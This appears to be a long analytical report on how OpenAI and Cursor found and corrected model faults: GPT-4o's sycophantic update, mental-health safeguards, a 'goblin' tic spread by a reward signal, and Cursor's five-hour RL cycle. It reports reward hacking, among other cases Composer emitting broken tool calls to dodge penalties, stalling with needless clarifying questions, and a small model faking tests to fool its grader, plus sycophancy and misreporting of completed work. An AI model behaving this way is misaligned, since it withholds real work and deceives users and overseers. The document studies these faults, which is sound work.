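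OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried the model liked it, despite the negative impressions of a few expert testers. It has since called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn users' approval will tend to do well on these measures whether or not its answers are better. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, though from fewer conversations.

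OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the launch. The company was researching related behaviour but had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked whether and how the company had told users that their earlier conversations might have been unsafe. A rollback changes only later answers, so people who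 have already acted on bad advice get no correction unless the company contacts them.

Monitoring after release worked faster in at least one later case. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI could catch the fault without waiting for complaints because it was already tracking those flags.

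### The slower correction

The rollback returned ChatGPT to an update from late March called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were at fault. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

A lasting correction needed retraining. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that became ChatGPT's default on 7 August, states that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than changes in training. For GPT-5, OpenAI tried to correct a problem with an earlier reward signal by adding another. It took conversations resembling real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training.

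GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better. The fast GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, or 64% lower, and GPT-5's slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

OpenAI made all these measurements itself. It doesn't explain in the card who or what assigned the scores, or whether it used the same grader in training and testing. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to give responses that grader scores highly, much as GPT-4o had learned to give responses users liked. The live results are better evidence than the fixed test because they come from a random sample of real responses, but they could have the same weakness.

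The correction lag was 133 days measured from the March update to the release of GPT-5, compared with five days for the April update. Even 133 days may understate the lag, because OpenAI (2026) says that it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but then restored it during the GPT-5 release, after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred its conversational style and warmth. Users' preferences had also helped to make the model flattering.

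OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It cited improvements in newer models and the fact that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but not sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in their custom assistants until 3 April. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would end developers' access to chatgpt-4o-latest on 16 February but keep other variants of GPT-4o available to them.

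### Conversations about mental distress

Flattery is most dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality or considering suicide. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators at that time searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company had records of these failures but did not know how many there were.

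The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused the deaths. The reporters' count doesn't establish what caused the crises or link them to the April update. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

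OpenAI again used a stopgap before retraining. On 2 September it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. By late September it was testing a system that could switch models for a single message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reposted by Willison (2025). On 3 October it released a retrained version of GPT-5's fast model, which it said now handled sensitive messages as well as the reasoning model did.

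OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work behind the retraining. Staff defined the kinds of harm, measured them, had outside clinicians check the definitions, retrained the model and measured again. More than 170 clinicians took part, by writing ideal replies, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI reported three sets of results:

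| Kind of conversation | Unwanted responses in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 (OpenAI's estimate) | Unwanted responses to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) | Acceptable responses to hard cases, August's GPT-5 → October's (automated grading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% |
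| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians' results are the most informative because people with relevant training compared the responses, more than 1,800 in total. They also show less improvement than the automated results. For psychosis and mania, the failure rate under automated grading fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%, while the clinicians found only 39% fewer unwanted responses. The two comparisons use different older models and possibly different conversations, so they don't contradict each other. But the new model has an advantage on the automated test because the same definitions guided both the retraining and the grading.

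The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of judgements. If half the responses were unwanted, two raters guessing independently would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement was well above chance. OpenAI's experts still disagreed about roughly one response in four, even though OpenAI had a more developed standard than the university tutors.

Live traffic is also difficult to measure because some serious problems appear in very few messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, yet reviewers would have to read about 30,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing one with such signs. An automatic detector can search far more messages, but most of its alarms may be false. In a million messages, 100 would contain such signs. A detector that caught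 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 flagged messages would be correctly flagged. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably.

Outside checks broadly support the claim of improvement. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The director of the Stanford lab said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study, also found a significant improvement, though GPT-5's responses to people who felt addicted to chatbots were weaker.

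The commercial pressure that had favoured HH remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Turning failures into tests

Because a fault corrected by retraining could return in a later model, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety testing of future releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) places the new tests in a collection called Production Benchmarks, built around cases where existing models had not yet given ideal responses.

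OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how the collection works in a later launch. The conversations represent difficult examples from real use. The new model replies to each one, another language model checks whether the reply breaks the relevant OpenAI policy, and the score is the share of replies that don't. OpenAI introduced these harder cases because models had nearly perfect scores on its older tests, so those tests could no longer show much improvement or decline.

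These hard cases, like the long chats that the tutors could filter for, are weak evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use. If a model fails in ten of 100,000 conversations and a developer builds a test from those ten, the model might fail most of the test while handling 99.99% of its traffic properly. The hard cases are still useful for comparing two models on a known weakness.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI also tried a test based on ordinary traffic. It took conversations with the earlier GPT-5.2, removed identifying details and the model's last reply, and had GPT-5.4 write a new reply, which an automatic system then labelled. From these labels, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguards acted, which means about one output in 2,100 would violate it.

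This method can reveal a rise in failures before anyone uses the new model, but it replaces only the last reply and keeps the earlier conversation, in which the user was responding to GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.4 had flattered that user from the first message, the conversation might have gone differently, and the test wouldn't show it. OpenAI also notes that usage changes over time and that it cannot perfectly recreate the original circumstances.

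Simulated conversations fill part of this gap. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI began testing its models against simulated users in long exchanges about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where each reply affects what the user writes next. Graders check all of the model's replies, not just the last. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the results again don't give the failure rate in ordinary use.

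A test set of past failures would have helped stop the April update only if someone had already recorded flattery as a failure and added examples. Replaying ordinary conversations would probably have produced plenty of flattering replies, but the automatic labels would have needed a category for flattery to catch them. In its research on this method, OpenAI tracked 20 categories of unwanted behaviour across about 1.3 million conversations. Faults outside the chosen categories can still get through, which is one reason to keep using expert testers, whose unease about the update OpenAI overruled in April.

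Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests, because the conversations are private. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores whether governments and independent researchers could use public collections of chats instead.

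## OpenAI's goblin problem: a cause found after the next model was in training

In November 2025 OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins and gremlins more often, mostly in metaphors. The mentions became more frequent over the next few models, and in the spring of 2026 the company traced them to a reward signal, much as it had traced the flattering update a year earlier. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it did the same. The harm was trivial, but OpenAI published the steps of its diagnosis, and developers could use most of them to diagnose a more serious fault.

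### Two investigations, four months apart

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, dates the first clear sign of the problem to the weeks after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to add both words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

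A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If one response in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have done so afterwards, and most users would not have noticed. OpenAI thought the level did not look especially alarming and seems not to have pursued it.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in mentions of goblins in March 2026. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* mentions users who complained that the word "goblin" turned up in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again, and this time it looked for the cause.

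### From the logs to a reward signal

Staff first found out where in ChatGPT the word "goblin" was appearing. Users could change ChatGPT's system prompt by choosing a personality. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT (66.7 ÷ 2.5, divided by 33.3 ÷ 97.5). OpenAI points out that if the models had simply picked up the word from internet fashion, it would have been spread more evenly.

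The prompt accounted for part of this, since a request for playful language could lead any model to use playful words. But mentions of goblins had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that personality training was amplifying them.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared the scores that each reward signal gave to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores it gave to responses to the same task without those words. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

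The comparison has to be between responses to the same task. Suppose a reward signal scores fantasy stories highly and tax advice poorly. Goblins appear mostly in the stories, so across all tasks, responses that mention goblins would score higher on average even if the word itself had no effect on the score.

OpenAI does not say how many datasets it audited or how large the differences in score were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature words scoring higher in 16 of them. If each result had been a coin toss, creature words would have scored higher in 16 or more of the 21 datasets only 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The audit doesn't show whether the signal rewarded the words themselves or a jokey style that often included them. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in finished responses and scoring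 them again, but it doesn't report doing so.

This reward did not directly explain the third of goblin mentions that came from outside Nerdy, where it had never applied. OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 5%, the rate without it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.1%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from responses with the Nerdy prompt to those without it. This is reasonable, but something else in the training could have raised both rates. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI has not published such a test.

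The blog post *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports that goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but fell by 3% under the default personality. The figures seem to come from one of OpenAI's charts. If they are right, very little of the latest growth had reached ordinary conversations by March. Yet GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Much of the spread may therefore have happened from one model to the next, through the data that OpenAI reused.

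### How reused outputs carried the habit forward

In OpenAI's account, the Nerdy reward favoured playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model began to mention goblins more often. Some of its responses then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and training on these examples taught the habit without any reward. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

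A simplified calculation shows why the habit can outlast the reward. Suppose people write half of the fine-tuning examples and mention goblins in one of every 10,000, while the current model writes the other half. Suppose also that reinforcement learning triples the model's rate before it writes them, and that the next model copies the average rate in its data. Per 10,000 responses:

next rate = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 × current rate

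The rate starts at 1 and rises to 2, then 3.5, then 5.75. If the developer then removes the reward, the 3 becomes a 1 and the rate falls to 3.4, 2.2 and 1.6 over the next three rounds. The rate takes several models to get close to normal, unless the developer also removes the goblins from the data.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later studied when a habit trained under one system prompt spreads to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they used goblins as one of four test habits, fine-tuned two small open models under 15 different system prompts, and measured how far each habit spread. They hypothesise that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so a habit spreads furthest when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to that default.

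The results mostly fit. After being trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B did so in 60% of responses under that prompt and 51% under others. The habit spread much less when the training prompt was "Playful Mentor", which sounds a lot like Nerdy. In that case, the rate was 62 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under others, which seems to count against simple transfer from Nerdy.

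But when Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then taught it flattery under other prompts, the flattery spread more widely than it did without the earlier training, and the gap shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. A commercial model goes through many rounds of training, so habits taught under a persona prompt may spread further than they would in a fresh experiment. The goblin experiments also taught the word through examples, whereas OpenAI's model first learned it through a reward.

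### Four corrections, one of them for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, soon after launching GPT-5.4. This removed the prompt that led to most of the goblin mentions. If Nerdy's users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. OpenAI's chart shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the company attributes to the retirement.

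OpenAI then removed the reward signal from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Both changes were aimed at the cause, but they could only help models that had not yet gone through the affected training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and when employees began testing it in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added a line to the Codex developer prompt forbidding the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Willison (2026) quoted the line from OpenAI's public code on 28 April, a day before the company explained it. According to Gizmodo, it appeared in the prompt twice. University of Pennsylvania researcher Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI, is quoted in Engadget's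 *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. He reasoned that the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the line, because system prompts are usually kept as short as possible.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the instruction a workaround, and OpenAI's post includes a command for starting Codex without it, for users who want the goblin references back. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* describes users who ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a separate tool for AI agents, and found that the model kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". These users may have been running the model without the instruction.

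OpenAI has not published how well the line in the prompt worked. In a more serious test of the same kind of fix, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept every harmful request, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26% of harmful requests, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

### Why a late diagnosis misses the next model

A change to training helps only the models that have yet to go through the step it changes. If a developer starts work on a new model before the previous one is out, there will usually be several in preparation when someone finds a fault:

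models in preparation = time to prepare one model ÷ time between releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April, but it doesn't say how long either took to train. A company that spends six months on each model and releases one every two months has three in preparation at any time, so a fault in the earliest stage of training could already be in all three. A fault in the fine-tuning data is easier to fix, because the developer can go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and repeat only the later steps.

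The developer can redo the training, hold the model back, or release it with a stopgap. OpenAI chose a stopgap for the goblin problem, and there seems to have been little reason to do more. A rollback would have been a poor option because mentions of goblins had been increasing since at least GPT-5.1, so users would have lost several generations of improvements.

OpenAI might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5 if it had found the cause earlier. It had counted mentions of goblins in November, and the comparison of reward scores that it ran in the spring might have pointed to the same signal then. OpenAI hasn't disclosed when GPT-5.5 started training, so it's unclear whether that would have been early enough. Tracing every word that becomes more common after a launch would be impractical. It would take less work to investigate a small oddity only when it grows from one model to the next, since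 that growth suggests that something in training is reinforcing it.

### Was the fix superficial?

Some critics argued that OpenAI had removed one odd reward and a list of words without showing that it understood the training process that had combined them into a habit. They said a process that can accidentally spread references to goblins can also spread something worse, and that a far more capable system might prevent its developers from undoing the change.

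This is an accurate description of the line in Codex, which left GPT-5.5's weights unchanged, but it is less accurate for the other corrections. OpenAI removed the signal that was raising the scores of creature words and cleaned the data that was passing them on. OpenAI also says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour and fixing problems at their source. These tools could be more useful than the fix itself, since the next accidental habit will probably be a different one.

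The critics' stronger objection is that OpenAI showed that the Nerdy reward scored creature words higher but didn't explain why, so it's unclear how a developer would avoid building another reward with an equally strange bias. A word filter also catches only the words on its list. OpenAI had to investigate further to find the raccoons and pigeons, and a filter for animals wouldn't catch an overuse of nautical metaphors.

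OpenAI corrected the training process in the spring of 2026. The best evidence of whether this fixed the models would be a count of goblins in those trained afterward. OpenAI's chart ends with GPT-5.5, and the company doesn't appear to have published a count for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore say whether the correction worked, and the correction lag for goblins has no known end date.

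Outsiders can test the models, but a habit like this is hard to find without the logs. Just before OpenAI published its explanation, a user of the forum LessWrong spent about an hour trying to get five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, to mention goblins, and described the results in *goblin mode 24 hours later*. When asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once and the newer models never did. The user took the results as evidence against training being the cause and leaned slightly towards the idea that coding personas sometimes triggered the mentions.

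The tests were sensible but too small. If a model mentions goblins in one response in a hundred, there is about a 10% chance that any of ten responses will mention them. Most of the questions also asked for one-word answers, too short for a metaphor, and none of the tests used the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI could count the word across all of ChatGPT, sort the counts by personality and check how its reward signals had scored similar responses.

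In the goblin case, OpenAI published about five months after its first count. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a later policy, from September 2026, under which OpenAI aims to publish reports of misaligned behaviour soon after observing it, even if it hasn't fully explained or mitigated the behaviour.

### What carries over to serious faults

Goblins were an unusually easy fault to investigate. Anyone can search a log for the word, two people will agree on whether it's there, and it appeared openly in the model's output. Dishonesty is harder to find, because a false claim about what an AI agent has done may look the same as a true one until someone checks it against a record of the agent's actions. OpenAI could sort its reward data by the word "goblin", but it would have needed a reliable way to recognise dishonesty before it could sort the data by that.

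Because the stakes were low, OpenAI could also leave the habit alone for four months in the winter and release GPT-5.5 in April knowing that the model still had it. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October 2026 release. GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with a task. Employees had found the fault before launch in both cases, so a developer with overlapping model generations can still avoid passing a known fault on to users, though it may have to cancel a release to do so.

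A habit that spreads from one prompt to another is more worrying when the habit is cheating. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a grader that it could fool by writing its own meaningless test. The model learned to do this in about half of its responses. It still cheated 54% of the time when given a prompt that explicitly prohibited such tricks.

They reduced this to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tried, and kept most of the gains in accuracy, by penalising the model during training whenever its behaviour without a system prompt drifted from the starting model's. They did not need to know what the cheating looked like, which would be a great advantage with faults that nobody has noticed yet. But they tested the method against one exploit in one small model, and the starting model never cheated. If a developer starts from a model that already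 has the fault, as can happen when one generation's outputs train the next, the penalty will help preserve it.

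## Cursor's five-hour retraining on user behaviour

OpenAI's changes to training took months to reach ChatGPT's users, but Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has retrained its own coding model, Composer, several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company uses reinforcement learning to train Composer on users' reactions. This lets Cursor release a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, as often as every five hours if the checkpoint passes its tests.

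Cursor can retrain this quickly partly because it both trains the model and runs the editor where people use it. It can see whether a user kept an edit, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to report a bad one.

### One cycle

In each cycle, the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) into reward signals. The training system then uses these signals to adjust the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and users' reactions to it become the data for the next cycle.

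Composer learns mostly in simulation, working on coding tasks in copies of a programmer's computer. Jackson and colleagues also wanted live data because the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer.

Two engineers discuss the drawbacks of live training in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times and the developer can compare the results, but with a live user it gets only one attempt. A strange answer in the editor also wastes the user's time, whereas in simulation it wastes only some computing time. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds that a model has to be good before live training can start, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give any feedback.

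Cursor keeps the details of Composer's reward secret. Cassano says only that it looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. The company has been more open about Tab, a smaller model that suggests the programmer's next change while they type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

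0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This means users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss.

### Why the data must come from the current model

Tab's cycle was even shorter than Composer's, at 1.5 to 2 hours. The reason for the hurry is in the formula behind the updates, the policy gradient theorem:

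∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

θ is the model's weights, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action and R is the reward. π is the probability that a model with those weights takes action a, and J is the average reward. The formula gives the direction to move the weights to raise J. In practice, the developer takes many logged actions, works out which change to the weights would make each one more likely, multiplies that change by the action's reward and averages the results (the E in the formula).

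The average is correct only if the logged actions came from the model that the developer is updating. Engineers call such data "on-policy" (the policy is the model). Even one update changes the weights, so the old logs then show what a slightly different model did.

Updating from old logs can push a change too far. Suppose users prefer six-line code comments, Composer writes ten-line ones, and each update shortens them by two lines. With fresh data, training stops shortening them after two updates, because users no longer prefer shorter ones. A developer who makes five updates from the original logs, in which shorter was always better, ends up with no comments. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to keep the data on-policy, or nearly so. They say that users' reactions are noisy even then, and that training needs large batches of them to make progress.

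According to Cassano, Cursor's training chips sit idle for long periods during live training while they wait for fresh data. In simulation, the company keeps them busy by accepting slightly older data. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training and trial runs that happen at the same time, with the machines switching to newer weights partway through a task so that the data doesn't fall far behind.

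*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier case of frequent retraining, in which Anthropic updated its models on fresh feedback roughly once a week. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to compare answers, whereas Cursor gets its feedback from people doing their own work. Cursor therefore gets far more feedback, but nobody has asked its users to judge the code carefully.

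### Small gains by Cursor's own measures

Cursor reports that in A/B tests on Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%.

These are the company's own figures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many people took part, how long the tests ran, how uncertain the results are or whether the percentages are relative. If they are relative, and one in ten follow-up messages expressed dissatisfaction before the training, the training prevented about three such messages per 1,000 follow-ups. That is a small change, though worth having at Cursor's scale. The figures also don't show whether the five-hour cycle was necessary, since Cursor hasn't published a comparison with the same training done once a week.

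Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe similar measures that Cursor uses when it tests the software connecting models to their tools. Cursor checks what share of the agent's code is still in the project after fixed intervals, and uses a language model to classify whether users' replies show that they were satisfied. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to the next feature, but something has probably gone wrong if they paste in an error report.

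None of these measures directly shows whether the code is correct, secure or easy to maintain. A user who doesn't notice a security hole will keep the edit, and a user who gives up in frustration may not send a follow-up. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the hidden defects, and a reward for kept edits would have counted most of those failures as successes. The improvement in latency is also ambiguous, because an agent can save time by avoiding wasted steps or by checking its work less.

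Other researchers have tried to learn more from a user's reply than whether the user was pleased. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares a model's original answer with the answer it would have given if it had already seen the user's next message, then trains the model towards the second answer. Training on real conversations from a public collection improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without making other abilities worse.

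But a reply can be hard to interpret. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one message may call for several changes, each suited to different tasks, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. A programmer who writes "just fix the bug" may want smaller edits in general, or may simply be in a hurry.

### Two faults caused by the reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when Composer's reward encouraged something that nobody wanted. Both involved ways to avoid a penalty.

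Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never received a negative reward.

When a valid attempt at a hard task failed, training made similar attempts less likely. Broken calls were neither rewarded nor penalised, so their share of the total rose as valid attempts became less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how anyone noticed the problem. Heule and Katz describe alerts that go off when tool errors rise well above a given model's usual level. Such alerts might catch a similar fault, but they could miss a gradual rise over dozens of checkpoints if the usual level is recalculated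 along the way.

The other fault was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it started to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

A simple reward with the same weakness would give 1 for an edit that the user keeps, −1 for one they reject and 0 for a question. If the user has a 40% chance of keeping the edit, its expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question scores better. Asking is reasonable if the request is ambiguous. But the chance can also be 40% because the request is clear and the task is hard, and then a question only delays the work. Tab's reward has the same structure, but Cursor wanted Tab to make no suggestion when it was unsure.

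Cursor's staff caught this fault when monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits was falling. They changed the reward function, and the share stabilised. Jackson and colleagues attribute the fault to a quirk in the old function that kept favouring questions however rare edits became, but they don't say what the quirk was or what replaced it. In the simple version above, a penalty of 0.3 for asking about a clear request would be enough to make the edit the better choice again. Jackson and colleagues give no dates for either fault, so the correction lag is unknown.

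Cursor argues that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done, so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes, in effect, a bug report. Its own examples only partly support this. Users who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance couldn't correct the model. The needless questions continued until staff looked at the edit rate. As with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, users' reactions helped only to the extent that the reward measured the right thing.

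### Where people check

A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 100,000 tokens in five hours. Reading one billion tokens in that time would take 10,000 people, and each retraining cycle uses several billion. Human reviewers therefore have to check something other than the individual conversations.

Users review individual edits and can reject one before it goes any further, which is synchronous oversight of that edit. But they are judging whether the code suits them today, and they don't see how their reaction will change the model for everyone else. Cursor's staff decide which reactions count, how much weight each gets and which tests a checkpoint must pass. These decisions are closer to anticipatory oversight. Staff exercise asynchronous oversight when they study the combined results and notice, for example, that edits are becoming rare.

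Cursor also gets slower, more detailed feedback. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about how Cursor trains its models, Robinson (2026) explains that users rate responses and leave comments, which the company sorts by the weakness they reveal. Its engineers use the models all day and report problems. Other models do some of the judging, and Heule and Katz mention an AI agent that searches the logs each week for new problems and opens tickets for them. At one checkpoint every five hours, about 34 could go out between two searches.

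The tests before release are the last check on each checkpoint, and Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person has to approve the results. Naman Jain (2026) writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor refreshes CursorBench only every few months, and that tests on live traffic catch regressions that the fixed suites miss, such as a response that an automatic grader marks correct but that is worse to work with. Cursor also has tests for unnecessary editing and for ambiguous requests, which are directly relevant to the clarifying-question fault, but it hasn't said whether it runs them in every cycle.

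A fixed test can also lose its value without anyone noticing at first. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a larger model, trained with SpaceXAI, and disclosed that an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally got into the training data. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so Cursor left that score out of the announcement and removed the code from the data for future models.

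Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss small regressions that add up. If each release lost 0.2 points on a test whose results normally vary by a point, nobody would see a significant change, but after a week of 34 releases the model would be almost seven points worse. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed version from a month earlier would reveal the decline.

### What a short cycle fixes

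A short retraining cycle prevents a lot of harm when users notice a fault and the reward reflects it. In the earlier example of 100 failures a day, about 21 would occur before a five-hour correction, instead of 1,400. A single update probably won't remove the whole fault, but even if each one removes only a fifth of the remaining failures, the total would be about 104.

Developers also find out quickly whether a correction works. After changing the reward for clarifying questions, Cursor's staff could have watched the edit rate over the next few checkpoints and adjusted the reward again within a day or two. Rolling back to the previous checkpoint also loses only a few hours of improvement. Rolling back is less helpful when a fault grew gradually, because there may be no recent version without it.

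If the reward encourages an unwanted habit, however, a short cycle makes the habit grow faster. Suppose each update makes it 2% more common. Two weeks of five-hour cycles include 67 updates, which would raise the habit from 1% of responses to 3.8%. A model updated weekly would have had only two updates, though each might have been a larger step. Faster training doesn't shorten the time people need to notice the habit, find its cause and agree on a new reward.

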